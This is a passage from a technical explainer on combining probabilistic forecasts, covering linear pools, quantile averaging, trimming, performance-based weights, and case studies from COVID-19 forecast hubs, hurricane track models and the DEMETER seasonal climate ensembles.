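A narrower ensemble is better only if it is still wide enough. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) proved in *Combining Predictive Distributions* that a linear pool of calibrated members is always too wide unless the members are identical. Each member gives some probability to values at or below what actually happened. If 105 people are admitted in the example, this probability is 0.93 for the first member and 0.31 for the second. Over many forecasts, a calibrated member's probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their variance is 1/12. The linear pool's probability is the average of its members' probabilities, here 0.62, and it varies less than theirs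 because they don't always move together. The pool's probabilities therefore bunch around the middle, which means that outcomes land near the centre of the pooled distribution more often than they would if its width were right.

The proof works for any positive weights that add up to one, so a hub can't solve the problem by reweighting its members. But it can correct the pool afterwards. *Combining Predictive Distributions* and, more recently, *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) describe a beta-transformed pool, which passes each pooled probability through a curve that the hub fits to past forecasts. In the example, the curve that turns a probability $p$ into $3p^2-2p^3$ would raise the pool's 92.0% chance of 120 admissions or fewer to 98.2%, making the upper tail slightly thinner than the quantile average's.

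*Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics* tested both orders of combining and correcting forecasts on 27 members of an influenza ensemble. Combining the members first and then correcting the ensemble gave better forecasts than correcting each member and then combining them. This result is expected from Gneiting and Ranjan's proof, because pooling the corrected members makes the forecast too wide again.

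### How overconfident the members have to be

The usual advice is to average quantiles when the members are calibrated and to use the linear pool when they are overconfident. Bracher, Koster and colleagues (2023) give this advice in *Learning to forecast*, where they explain how they combined a class of students' weather and stock-market forecasts. The formulas for the error of an average show roughly how overconfident the members must be before the linear pool is better.

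Suppose many equally good, unbiased members have normally distributed errors with a variance of 100 and an error correlation of 0.6, roughly the figure for US forecasts of COVID-19 cases. Their mean then has an error variance of 60, and the members' spread around it is 40. If every member states its own variance correctly as 100, quantile averaging also states 100 and the linear pool states 140. Both are too wide, since averaging has made the ensemble more accurate than its members. Quantile averaging is right if the members state a variance of 60, and the linear pool is right if they state only 20. In terms of 95% intervals, this means:

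| Coverage of members' intervals | Coverage of quantile average's | Coverage of linear pool's |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | over 99% |
| 87% | 95% | 99% |
| 78% | 89% | 98% |
| 62% | 74% | 95% |

At this error correlation, the linear pool's variance is closer than the quantile average's to the variance of the ensemble's error only if the members' 95% intervals contain less than about 78% of outcomes. With a correlation below 0.5, a linear pool of many members would be too wide however overconfident they were, because the variance among their forecasts alone would exceed the variance of the ensemble's error.

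Weather forecasters often have members near the top of the table. *A framework for probabilistic weather forecast post-processing across models and lead times* (2020) corrects each weather model's output to calibrate it, then averages the quantiles so that differences between models don't widen the combined forecast. This should keep the combined forecast calibrated as long as the corrected models' errors are highly correlated, because their average is then hardly more accurate than any one of them.

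Shandross and colleagues rebuilt ensembles from 42 FluSight models' forecasts of influenza hospital admissions over the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons and scored them for the states and territories. The ten models that forecast regularly were typically overconfident: their 95% intervals had a median coverage of about 71%.

| Ensemble | Relative WIS | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals |
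|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.73 | 57% | 96% |
| Median of quantiles | 0.80 | 48% | 81% |
| Mean of quantiles | 0.84 | 46% | 78% |

For members with 71% coverage, the calculation above predicts coverage of about 83% for a quantile average and 97% for a linear pool. These figures are close to the observed 78% and 96% partly by luck, since the calculation uses an error correlation from a different disease. The linear pool's advantage came entirely from its width, because its central forecasts were no more accurate than the quantile median's. It did best around the sharp peak of December 2022, when the members were badly overconfident, while the quantile ensembles did better in the milder season. Shandross and colleagues warn that linear pools of short-term forecasts are usually too wide, and that both seasons were unusual.

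WIS may slightly favour quantile averaging. It approximates the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), and *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (2025) shows that CRPS ranks a forecast with half the correct variance above one with double the correct variance. The logarithmic score ranks them the other way round. The difference is small for normal distributions, where halving the variance worsens the expected CRPS by 2.5% and doubling it by 3.5%. Because these penalties are small, two ensembles can have nearly the same WIS but very different coverage.

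Evidence from expert judgement is mixed. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, reanalysed 49 studies in which panels of experts gave probability distributions. A calibration test rejected the quantile average at the 5% level in 28 of the studies, but rejected the equally weighted linear pool in only two, about as many as expected by chance. The quantile averages were the narrowest forecasts, and experts are often already overconfident. In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, however, Lichtendahl and colleagues found that the quantile average beat the linear pool for both economic growth and inflation, even where the pool was overconfident and averaging quantiles made the forecast narrower. They suggest that the shape of the quantile average can make up for its narrowness. Cooke tested only calibration, while Lichtendahl and colleagues also compared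 accuracy.

*Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions* (2023) concludes from this conflicting advice that forecasters should choose between the two methods empirically. It also proposes a compromise. On a graph of cumulative probability against value, quantile averaging averages horizontally and the linear pool averages vertically. A forecaster can also average at an angle in between, using the angle that would have worked best in the past.

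### Sampling noise and rival assumptions

Some hubs can't use past scores to choose a rule. Scenario projections, for example, estimate what would happen if certain assumptions held, such as a given level of vaccination. Those assumptions rarely come true exactly, so there is often no outcome to score the projection against. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, argue that a hub in this position should consider why its members disagree.

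If the members are all imperfect estimates of one true distribution, their differences are like sampling noise, and quantile averaging cancels them. But their disagreement is part of the uncertainty if they make rival assumptions about the world, only one of which can be right, and the linear pool keeps that disagreement.

Suppose one member assumes that a new variant will spread and forecasts 140 admissions, and another assumes that it won't and forecasts 60, each with a standard deviation of 10. The quantile average has a 95% interval of about 80 to 120, but each member gives that range only about a 2% chance. The linear pool has two peaks, one at 60 and one at 140.

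Howerton, Runge and colleagues tested the argument on simulated epidemics in a population of 1,000. Four models assumed different transmission rates. Two also assumed lasting immunity, while the other two assumed immunity that fades after 26 weeks on average. If immunity lasts, fewer than 1,000 people can be infected in a year, but if it fades and the disease persists, there are 1,500 to 2,000 infections. The linear pool had a peak in each range. The quantile average put its second peak between 1,000 and 1,500, where few simulated epidemics ended up. The linear pool scored better than the quantile average on 84% of the possible outcomes generated from the models' own assumptions.

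The same four models gave a different result for the number of cases in the worst week. That week comes in the first wave, before immunity fades, so for this target the models differed only in their transmission rates. Quantile averaging scored better than probability averaging on 54% of outcomes, and on 71% when the true transmission rate was the average of the four models' rates. The best rule can therefore differ between two targets that the same models forecast.

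These results come from a favourable test, because one of the models' assumptions about immunity was always correct and the true transmission rate was always within their range. A real hub also has to work out which kind of disagreement its members have, often without knowing much about how they work. When some members share an assumption and differ only by noise, Howerton, Runge and colleagues suggest using one rule within groups of similar members and the other across groups.

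The choice of method can change a decision. Using the linear pool when the members differ only by noise exaggerates the chance of extreme outcomes and may lead an agency to take more drastic measures than it needs. Averaging quantiles when the members rest on rival assumptions can leave it unprepared. *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty* describes COVID-19 projections that varied at least as much between teams as within any one team's projection. A single team typically captured less than half of the combined uncertainty. Averaging quantiles would have discarded most of the rest, because it produces intervals only as wide as the average member's. Decision-makers need accurate tails to compare the risks of different policies. For a county with 200 hospital beds, two of the policies had similar median peaks, but the chance of running out of beds was 34%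 under one and 11% under the other.

### Trimming

One outlying member can make a linear pool much too wide. Exterior trimming reduces its influence by leaving out the highest and lowest probabilities at each value. If five members give probabilities of 10%, 70%, 80%, 85% and 95% that admissions will be 120 or fewer, the plain pool gives 68%. Without the 10% and the 95%, it gives 78%. The hub repeats this at every value and may leave out different members each time, so a member that is extreme in one part of the distribution can still contribute to another. Interior trimming leaves out the middle probabilities instead, which widens the pool and suits members that are overconfident and close together.

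Taking the median of the members instead of their mean is the most extreme form of exterior trimming. The median of the members' probabilities usually gives the same distribution as the median of their quantiles, so hubs that publish a median ensemble rarely need to choose between the two.

In another simulation, Howerton, Runge and colleagues added a fifth model with a transmission rate well above the true rate. For the worst week, the trimmed linear pool then beat the untrimmed one on 69% of outcomes, although a quantile average was the best ensemble for most of those outcomes. For total cases over the year, one of the two linear pools was best on 70% of outcomes, more often the trimmed one.

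### The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub

The largest real test of these ideas comes from the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, set up in December 2020 to look months ahead rather than the one to four weeks covered by the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) evaluates its first sixteen rounds, which ran from February 2021 to November 2022. The hub published all but two of them, a practice round and a round whose projections the Omicron variant made obsolete before their release.

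In each round, four to nine teams projected weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths for 12 to 52 weeks. Nearly every round had four scenarios, which combined two levels of one uncertain factor with two levels of another, such as high or low vaccine uptake with a more or less transmissible variant. Teams submitted 23 quantiles for each projection. From the fourth round on, the hub combined the projections with a trimmed linear pool, because by then the organisers believed the models represented different hypotheses about the epidemic.

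A projection can fail because its assumptions didn't come true or because the models were wrong about what would follow from them. To separate the two, Howerton, Contamin and colleagues scored the models only on the scenarios closest to what happened, and only until an unanticipated variant became dominant. That left 31% of the combinations of scenario and week.

In those weeks, the trimmed pool had a better WIS than both the untrimmed pool and a median of quantiles. Across 42 comparisons, one for each of the three targets in each round, it ranked first among all the forecasts, including the individual members, in 19 and in the top three in 39. No single model came first as often. The pool was also much better calibrated than its members. Its 95% intervals contained 79% of outcomes for cases, 80% for admissions and 78% for deaths, compared with 40% to 42% for the typical member.

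The members were so overconfident that keeping their disagreement was clearly worthwhile, and the trimmed pool was still too narrow. The untrimmed pool was wider, but its worse WIS suggests that much of the extra width came from outliers. In a round with only four teams, trimming leaves two probabilities at each value, so the result may depend heavily on which teams take part.

The pool's WIS was 46% lower than the baseline's for cases, 39% lower for admissions and 58% lower for deaths. It was 48%, 41% and 104% worse than that of the Forecast Hub's four-week-ahead ensemble. That comparison mostly favours the forecasts, which used data from four weeks before each target, whereas the projections could be many months old. But it favours the projections in one way, because the evaluators picked the projections' scenarios afterwards, while the forecasters had to predict what would happen.

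### When the assumed scenario did not happen

The evaluators could check 19 of the 28 uncertain factors against later data, and 14 of those fell between the two levels that the scenarios had assumed. But in seven of the fourteen rounds, the dominant variant changed in a way the scenarios had not allowed for, on average 22 weeks into the projection. Publication came about five weeks after a round's scenarios were final, so users had on average about four months of relevant projections.

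Projections should do best in the weeks and scenarios closest to reality, and they did in 24 of the 42 comparisons. In the other 18, projections from the wrong scenario, or from weeks after a new variant had taken over, scored at least as well. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues conclude that the ensemble was sometimes right for the wrong reasons. A hub that scored such projections without checking their assumptions could easily mistake luck for skill.

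Correct assumptions didn't guarantee good projections either. Two rounds in mid-2021 assumed a range of transmission rates that included the Delta variant's true rate, but they missed the timing and size of the Delta wave and had the worst scores of the whole period. Vaccine protection faded faster than expected, and people changed their behaviour when cases were low in early summer. A linear pool can include uncertainty about waning protection and behaviour only if its members disagree about them. By contrast, the two rounds at the start of the Omicron wave beat the four-week-ahead forecasts for cases and admissions. Early data from South Africa had helped the organisers set realistic assumptions.

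Disagreement among the models wasn't always informative. In a round that began after the first Omicron wave, the teams used the same average duration of immunity but different curves for how it faded, and some models were highly sensitive to that detail. The models disagreed widely and the ensemble did badly. Over all rounds, the ensemble's median showed growth in only 24% of the periods when the epidemic was growing, so pooling didn't solve the problem short-term ensembles have with turning points.

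### Updating a scenario ensemble as data arrive

Many teams spend weeks producing scenario projections, so hubs rarely revise them, even after data have shown some of them to be wrong. Fiandrino, Paolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive multi-model ensembles for improved epidemic projections and decision support*, propose revising the ensemble without new submissions from the teams. Their method needs the individual simulated trajectories behind the projections, each a possible week-by-week course of the epidemic. Pooling all the members' trajectories gives a linear pool. As new counts come in, the adaptive ensemble selects the trajectories that fit them and bases the rest of the projection on those. The method resembles particle filtering, which simulates many possible paths and drops those that the observations contradict.

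Fiandrino and colleagues tested this on projections of influenza admissions from the US Flu Scenario Modeling Hub for the winters of 2023–24 and 2024–25. The adaptive ensemble was more accurate than the hub's original ensemble on several scores, both nationally and at finer scales, partly because it used data from the season itself, which the original projections could not. The method also gives each scenario a probability that changes as data arrive, and it identified the most likely scenario early in both winters. These probabilities could be more useful to a health agency than the gain in accuracy, since scenario hubs usually don't say which scenario is most likely.

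The adaptive ensemble also beat a baseline at short-term forecasts of admissions, but the test was retrospective. A baseline is also easier to beat than the FluSight ensemble, which uses the same kind of data. The method can only choose among trajectories that the teams have simulated. If none of them includes a variant like Omicron, the ensemble will select the least bad ones, and its forecast may still be far from what happens.

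## Mean, median or weights based on past performance

A hub must also decide how much each member counts. An untrained ensemble treats all members alike and takes their mean or median, while a trained ensemble weights or selects members based on their past scores. Organisers of the US and European COVID-19 hubs compared these options on the same forecasts, combining the members' values at each quantile level.

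### Faulty forecasts

Suppose five members forecast 180, 190, 200, 210 and 220 deaths for next week. The mean and the median are both 200. Then a software error turns 220 into 22,000. The mean jumps to 4,556, but the median is still 200, because it depends only on which forecast is in the middle. One faulty forecast can move the median only as far as 190 or 210, however large the error. It takes three faulty forecasts to make the median absurd.

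In February 2021, Ohio reported a large batch of earlier deaths all at once. Ray, Brooks and colleagues, in a 2021 report on the US hub's experiments, found that about a third of that week's forecasts for Ohio predicted far more deaths than the state had ever reported. The median ensemble's forecast stayed reasonable, though it was probably somewhat high, because when a third of the forecasts are far too high, the overall median is the 75th percentile of the rest. A trained ensemble that averaged its members' quantiles produced an unreasonable forecast even though it gave the faulty members little weight. For example, a member with a weight of 1% that forecasts 100,000 deaths adds 1,000 to a weighted mean.

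Staff at the US COVID-19 hub removed anomalous forecasts by hand in its first months, and stopped when the hub switched to a median in July 2020. The European hub started with a mean in March 2021 and switched to a median on 26 July, after anomalous forecasts had made the ensemble's intervals extremely wide.

Sherratt and colleagues later rebuilt the European hub's forecasts under four rules. The weighted rules gave each member a weight inversely proportional to its relative WIS. The table shows each rule's score relative to the baseline, which scores 1.

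| Target | Mean | Median | Weighted mean | Weighted median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, 1 week ahead | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Cases, 2 weeks | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Cases, 3 weeks | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Cases, 4 weeks | 1.12 | 0.78 | 1.07 | 0.86 |
| Deaths, 1 week | 1.81 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Deaths, 2 weeks | 1.29 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Deaths, 3 weeks | 1.17 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
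| Deaths, 4 weeks | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.67 |

For deaths one week ahead, the hub's mean ensemble scored 81% worse than the baseline, while the median of the same forecasts scored 39% better. A few very bad forecasts could account for most of the difference, because the scores are averages of ratios. If the mean had scored 0.61 in 31 of the 32 countries, a score of 39 in the last one would raise its average to 1.81. Weighting the models by past performance restored most of the accuracy the mean had lost, presumably because the models that produced the worst forecasts had poor past scores and so got little weight. But the weighted median never beat the unweighted one.

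The median is only slightly less accurate than the mean when no member's forecast is faulty. If members' errors were independent and normally distributed, the median of many forecasts would have an error variance about 57% higher than the mean's. But real members share much of their error, and the shared part affects the mean and median equally. With an error correlation of 0.6, the median's typical error is less than 1% higher than the mean's for 28 members and about 2.5% higher for five.

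The median's other drawback is that it discounts correct outliers as well as faulty ones. In July 2021, Karlen-pypm was the only model in the US hub that correctly forecast rapid growth in cases at the start of the Delta wave, and a median gave its forecast almost no influence. Automatically deleting outliers would have removed that forecast entirely. Median ensembles also tended to forecast lower numbers than mean ensembles, which worsened their calibration for cases because the case forecasts were already too low.

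### Turning past scores into weights

If some members are reliably better than others, a hub should be able to improve its forecasts by giving them more weight. Brooks, Ray and colleagues tried this on the US hub's death forecasts in 2020. Each week, they chose the weights that would have given the ensemble the best WIS over the previous four weeks. They fitted separate weights for the lower tail, middle and upper tail of the distribution, so fifty models would need 150 weights. The weighted ensemble was about as accurate as the plain median, and the hub kept the median because it was simpler and more robust to sudden changes in the members.

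The method that the hub eventually adopted has far fewer numbers to estimate. Ray, Brooks and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, describe the steps. Each week, the hub calculates every member's relative WIS over the previous 12 weeks and keeps the ten best members. A member with a relative WIS of $S_m$ then gets the weight

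$$w_m=\frac{e^{-\lambda S_m}}{\sum_j e^{-\lambda S_j}}$$

The number $\lambda$ controls how strongly the hub favours the better members. If three members have relative WIS values of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, each gets a third of the weight when $\lambda$ is 0. When $\lambda$ is 5, they get 67%, 24% and 9%. When it is 10, the best member gets 87%. Each week the hub tries a range of $\lambda$ values and uses the one that would have given the ensemble the lowest WIS over the training window. If a member hasn't forecast a particular state, the hub sets its weight there to zero and scales up the others.

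The hub can use these weights in a mean or in a median. To find the weighted median, it sorts the members' values and adds up their weights, starting from the lowest value, until they reach half of the total weight. A member with more than half the weight therefore determines the forecast almost alone, and the ensemble no longer protects against that member's faults.

Ray and colleagues also tried longer and shorter training windows and separate weights for each horizon or quantile level, but none of these brought a strong or consistent gain. Optimising the ensemble's WIS directly worked about as well at its best, but was more sensitive to window length and the number of members.

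### Better for deaths, worse for cases

During the development period, from late July 2020 to April 2021, Ray and colleagues' trained ensembles beat the plain median for both cases and deaths. They then fixed their choices on 3 May 2021 and tested them on new forecasts until 14 March 2022, a period that included the Delta and Omicron waves. The trained ensembles were still better for deaths but much worse for cases. For cases, the weighted median's average WIS was about 2,400 higher than the plain median's, and the weighted mean's was about 2,000 higher.

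The trained ensemble's advantage depended on how steady its members were. A few models, such as Karlen-pypm and UMass-MechBayes, were consistently good at forecasting deaths, and the trained ensemble gave them more weight and beat the plain median in nearly every week. For cases, it did well while LNQ-ens1 was contributing. When that model left the hub in June 2021, most of its weight went to Karlen-pypm, which had the best scores in the hub in July, as the Delta wave began. Karlen-pypm then forecast continued growth as the wave started to wane, and within weeks it had the worst scores. Similarly, JHUAPL-Bucky was one of the few models to capture the rise of the Omicron wave, but it overshot near the peak.

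In both waves, the weights shifted towards a model just as its forecasts were getting worse. Some delay is unavoidable, because the hub can't score a four-week-ahead forecast until four weeks have passed. Ray and colleagues also calculated the best weights for each week in hindsight, and found that one week's best weights did little to predict the next week's.

A model that extends the recent trend does well in most weeks, because most weeks are not turning points. Weighting by past performance therefore gives it increasing weight until the trend breaks. On 11 January 2021, when cases were close to their national peak, two models held about 80% of the weight in one of the hub's experimental ensembles, and its forecast of cases in Oklahoma was too high. For deaths, however, the best-scoring models could often use reported cases to anticipate a turn.

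In Europe, the trained ensembles also did worse than the plain median, for deaths as well as cases. About half of the European models covered only a few countries, so when the hub picked the ten best models overall, many countries had forecasts from only a few of them. Ray and colleagues suggest keeping all members or estimating weights separately for groups of countries, but they didn't test either idea.

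The US hub adopted trained weights for deaths in November 2021, more than a year after its first experiments. In January 2022, it limited any one member's weight to 30%. Ray and colleagues had tried limits from 10% to 50% on past forecasts. For cases, limits of 20% or 30% improved the forecasts substantially, mostly near the peaks of waves. For deaths, a limit of 30% or more made little difference, because the trained ensemble rarely gave one model a large weight anyway. A limit of 10%, which amounts to a plain median of the ten best members, didn't help with either. The researchers chose the limit after seeing how the ensemble had failed without one, so the improvement for cases is probably larger than a hub could expect in a new wave.

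### Training on revised data

The US test is more trustworthy than many comparisons of this kind because Ray and colleagues trained the weights only on the data available at the time. Suppose a state reports 900 deaths for a week, but 700 of them happened earlier. Model A forecast 210 deaths, and model B forecast 850 because it assumed an unrealistic growth rate. On the day of the report, A seems to have missed by 690 and B by only 50, so a trained ensemble shifts weight to B. Months later, the state moves the old deaths to the correct weeks and the count falls to 200, which changes A's error to 10 and B's to 650.

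A researcher who rebuilds the ensemble from the corrected figures gives the weight to model A, which the hub couldn't have known to do, so the trained ensemble looks better than it would have been in practice. An untrained median doesn't use past scores and gets no such advantage, so the comparison favours the trained method. Researchers can still use the corrected figures to judge the final forecasts, as Ray and colleagues did with data from May 2022.

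Choosing the method in hindsight can also make a trained ensemble look better than it would have been in real use. In the hub's 2021 report, the best trained ensemble learned its weights from the full history of past forecasts, but nobody could have known in advance that this version would do best. Ray and colleagues found that a hub that switched each week to whichever method had done best so far would have done less well than this version, though still better than the plain median for deaths. Fixing the methods in May 2021, before the test began, avoided this problem.

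### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Economists found the same pattern decades before the pandemic. According to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015), Stock and Watson coined the term "forecast combination puzzle" for the repeated finding that simple combinations beat sophisticated ones. This is puzzling because a forecaster who can choose any weights can choose equal ones, so the best weights can't do worse than equal weights.

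Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute it to the error in estimating the weights from a limited number of past forecasts. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, work out what this error costs. Take two unbiased forecasts, let $w$ be the weight on the first and $w^*$ the best possible weight, and let $D$ be the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. For any fixed weight, the combination's error variance is

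$$V(w)=V(w^*)+(w-w^*)^2D$$

If the forecaster estimates the weight from separate data, and the estimate is right on average, the expected error variance becomes

$$V(w^*)+\operatorname{var}(w)\,D$$

Equal weights add $(0.5-w^*)^2D$ to the expected squared error, and estimated weights add $\operatorname{var}(w)D$. Estimating the weights is therefore worthwhile only if the estimate is typically closer to the best weight, $w^*$, than one half is.

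Suppose the worse forecast's typical error is 20% larger than the better one's and their errors have a correlation of 0.6. If the better forecast has an error variance of 1, the best weight on it is 0.72. The combination then has a variance of 0.92, compared with 0.97 for equal weights. An estimated weight does better than equal weights only if its standard error is below 0.22. With normally distributed errors, estimating the weight that precisely takes about 20 independent past forecasts. If the worse forecast's error is only 10% larger, beating equal weights takes about 70 past forecasts, and even the best weight would reduce the variance by only about 1%.

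Twelve weeks of forecasts for fifty states provide far fewer than 600 independent tests, because errors cluster within waves. An ensemble of ten members also has nine weights to estimate, compared with one weight for two members, since the weights sum to one. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of research, concludes that the potential gain over equal weights is often too small to make up for the error in estimating the weights.

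Claeskens and colleagues also show that estimated weights can bias the combined forecast. If one of two members tends to get more weight when its forecast is high relative to the other's, the combined forecast is too high on average, even if both members are unbiased. Something like this may have happened with COVID-19 cases near the peaks, when the trained ensembles gave most weight to models that were forecasting continued growth.

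For forecasters who still want weights, Smith and Wallis recommend basing them only on each member's past accuracy and ignoring the correlations between members' errors. With ten members, this means estimating ten variances but not the 45 covariances. The US hub's formula also scores each member separately. The disadvantage is that two near-copies of a good model both get a high weight, and Ray and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't account for such redundancy.

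Besides estimation error, *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* lists as an explanation sudden changes in the process being forecast. Such changes, like a new variant or the departure of the best model, make past accuracy a poor guide.

Part of the puzzle may also be that differences are hard to detect. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) shows that standard accuracy tests often fail to distinguish two combinations of the same members with different weights, because variability in the members' forecasts can hide even large differences due to the weights. A test that finds no gain from weighting is therefore weak evidence that there is none. For US deaths, the gain from weighting was consistent enough to see week after week.

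### A member far ahead of the rest

Equal weights are a bad choice when one member is consistently much better than the others. Hurricane forecasting now has such a member in Google DeepMind's AI model, which became available to forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center in 2025. These forecasters use many individual models, as well as consensus aids that combine them. One of the best aids, the HFIP Corrected Consensus Approach (HCCA), is a trained ensemble that uses the best-performing models and corrects their biases as a season goes on.

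WPLG Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) reports preliminary figures from James Franklin, a retired National Hurricane Center forecaster, that rank DeepMind's model first that season for both storm track and wind intensity. The model also beat the corrected consensus models and the center's official track forecasts. In its own report on the season, however, the National Hurricane Center (2026) found that its official Atlantic track forecasts generally beat most individual and consensus models, and that DeepMind's were slightly better at short range. For Hurricane Melissa, which hit Jamaica that October, slides from NOAA, the center's parent agency, rate DeepMind's track forecasts as comparable to or slightly better than the official ones and well ahead of every other individual model.

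DeepMind's model extended its lead in track forecasting in 2026. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports Franklin's figures up to 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. DeepMind's model beat the official track forecasts by up to 30% at five days. It also beat HCCA, most clearly at four and five days.

With a gap that large, averaging can add little. If DeepMind's five-day error is 30% lower than another forecast's, the other's error is 43% larger than DeepMind's. The condition for two unbiased forecasts then implies that their plain average beats DeepMind's forecast only if the correlation between their errors is below about 0.34. The correlation is unlikely to be that low when the models forecast the same storm from much the same observations.

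Hurricane Isaias, which struck Florida in October 2026, shows how weaker members can make an average less accurate. Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, reports an analysis by the weather company HurriLab. DeepMind's model was the most accurate, followed by the European and American AI ensembles. The traditional physics-based European and American ensembles put the landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late, with track errors more than double the five-year average. Because both missed in the same direction, giving them the same weight as the AI models would have pulled the forecast away from the part of the coast that the storm hit. This was a single storm, but DeepMind's model was also ahead over the whole season.

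A forecaster who picked DeepMind's model for hurricane tracks in 2026 because of its 2025 results would have chosen well. The same approach would not have worked with the leading COVID-19 models in Germany and Poland. Selecting a model by past performance suits hurricanes better than epidemics because forecasters learn a storm's actual path within days, and people's reactions to the forecast don't change that path.

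DeepMind's forecast is itself the mean of an ensemble of many runs of one system, so its success isn't evidence against averaging as such. Comparing it with the official forecast isn't a clean test of machines against people either, because the center has used DeepMind's model in making its forecasts since 2025 (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). The center's forecasters also deliberately give up some accuracy to keep their forecasts steady, because an evacuation is hard to plan around a track that jumps every six hours. DeepMind's forecasts for Hurricane Lowell in September 2026 had much smaller errors than the official ones, but at first they jumped far more.

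DeepMind's model was the best at forecasting tracks but not consistently the best at forecasting intensity. It led on intensity in the preliminary 2025 figures, but up to early September 2026 HCCA was the most accurate and DeepMind's model was about level with the official forecast. A forecaster who switched from the consensus to DeepMind's model after 2025 would have had more accurate track forecasts but less accurate intensity forecasts. The gap between track and intensity performance was even wider for the European Centre's AI model in 2025, when its track forecasts were about as good as DeepMind's but its intensity forecasts were worse than using the historical average.

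## Seasonal climate forecasts and the gain from combining overconfident models

Hurricane forecasts cover the next few days, while seasonal forecasts predict average conditions months ahead, such as whether next summer will be warmer or wetter than usual. Nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day that far ahead, but sea temperatures change slowly and affect the odds of a warm or wet season. The best-known influence is El Niño, an occasional warming of the tropical Pacific that alters rainfall and temperature across much of the world.

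A forecasting centre runs its model many times from slightly different starting states, because nobody knows the exact state of the ocean and atmosphere today. If six of nine runs come out warmer than usual, the centre can put the chance of a warm season at 67%. The differences among these runs, called the within-model spread, reflect uncertainty about the starting state but not the model's own faults, which all its runs share. The differences between the averages of different models, called the between-model spread, give some idea of how large those faults are. Pooling the runs of several models gives a linear pool, which contains both kinds of spread. Climate scientists often call the runs members too, but the members that matter for combining are the models, because a model's runs share its faults.

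Centres can test a seasonal model by running it on past seasons, starting from the conditions at the time. They also subtract the model's long-run average from its forecasts, which removes any constant bias. But even 40 years of these hindcasts give only 40 tests of a summer forecast.

### DEMETER

The European Union's DEMETER project ran seven models of the ocean and atmosphere on one supercomputer. Three came from French institutes, and the others from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and from centres in Italy, Germany and the United Kingdom. Each model made nine six-month runs from the start of each February, May, August and November from 1980 to 2001. Hagedorn, Doblas-Reyes and Palmer (2005), in *The rationale behind the success of multi-model ensembles in seasonal forecasting*, pooled the 63 runs from each start date with equal weight and compared the pool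 with each model.

For sea temperatures in the central tropical Pacific, the correlation between forecast and observed departures from normal was on average about 10% lower for the single models than for the pool. The pool's advantage over the best model for each season and forecast horizon never exceeded 8%, and in a few cases a single model matched or beat the pool.

But the best model changed across the eight combinations of season and horizon. Six of the seven models ranked first at least once, and one that ranked first in two cases ranked last in another. The model that ranked first most often had a correlation 30% lower than the pool's for one set of forecasts from February. Hagedorn and colleagues therefore argue that a fair test compares the pool with one model chosen for all cases.

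The gain was larger for probabilities. The Brier skill score measures how much a forecast reduces squared error compared with always predicting the event's long-run frequency. It equals a calibration score plus a resolution score, minus 1. A calibration score of 1 is perfect, and resolution measures how well the forecast separates seasons in which the event is likely from those in which it isn't. The table covers forecasts made in May of whether summer in the tropics would be warmer than average.

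| Forecast | Years | Runs | Skill score | Calibration | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven single models | 1980–2001 | 9 each | −0.06 to 0.10 | 0.84 to 0.93 | 0.10 to 0.17 |
| Pool of seven | 1980–2001 | 63 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| ECMWF's model alone | 1987–1999 | 54 | 0.17 | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| Pool of seven | 1987–1999 | 54 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 0.23 |

All seven models were overconfident. The last two rows compare the pool with a single model with equally many runs, to check whether the pool won only because it had more runs. The pool still won, and about two-thirds of that gain came from better calibration. But its lead was only about half as large as its lead over the best nine-run model, so extra runs probably account for much of the gain in the first two rows. The two comparisons cover different years, so this estimate is rough.

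For summer rainfall in the tropics, a pair of weak models could do worse than one of the best models with 18 runs, but every combination of three models beat every individual model with 27 runs.

A poor model could help because none was poor at everything. Model 6 was usually among the worst for sea temperatures but as good as the leading models for air pressure over Europe. For one point in the tropical Pacific in the summer of 1987, models 6 and 7 gave a 100% chance that the sea would be more than 1°C warmer than usual, and the other five gave 0%. The sea did get that warm. The pool had given about 30%, so its squared error was about 0.5, compared with 0 for models 6 and 7 and 1 for the other five. If the sea had stayed cooler, the pool's error would have been about 0.1, and models 6 and 7 would have had errors of 1.

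Hagedorn and colleagues would still leave out a model that was consistently worse than the rest. Smith et al. challenge the claim that the pool is better than the best model for DEMETER and its successor, ENSEMBLES, and suggest blending the simulations with simple statistical models.

### How a pool can beat its best member

Weigel, Liniger and Appenzeller (2008), in *Can multi-model combination really enhance the prediction skill of probabilistic ensemble forecasts?*, explained DEMETER's result with artificial forecasts whose faults they could control. The equations are simplest in a later version, which Weigel, in *Multimodels on seasonal and multidecadal time-scales*, describes. It starts with what happens. The season's temperature $x$, measured from the long-run average, is a predictable signal $\mu$ plus an unpredictable part:

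$$x=\mu+\varepsilon_x$$

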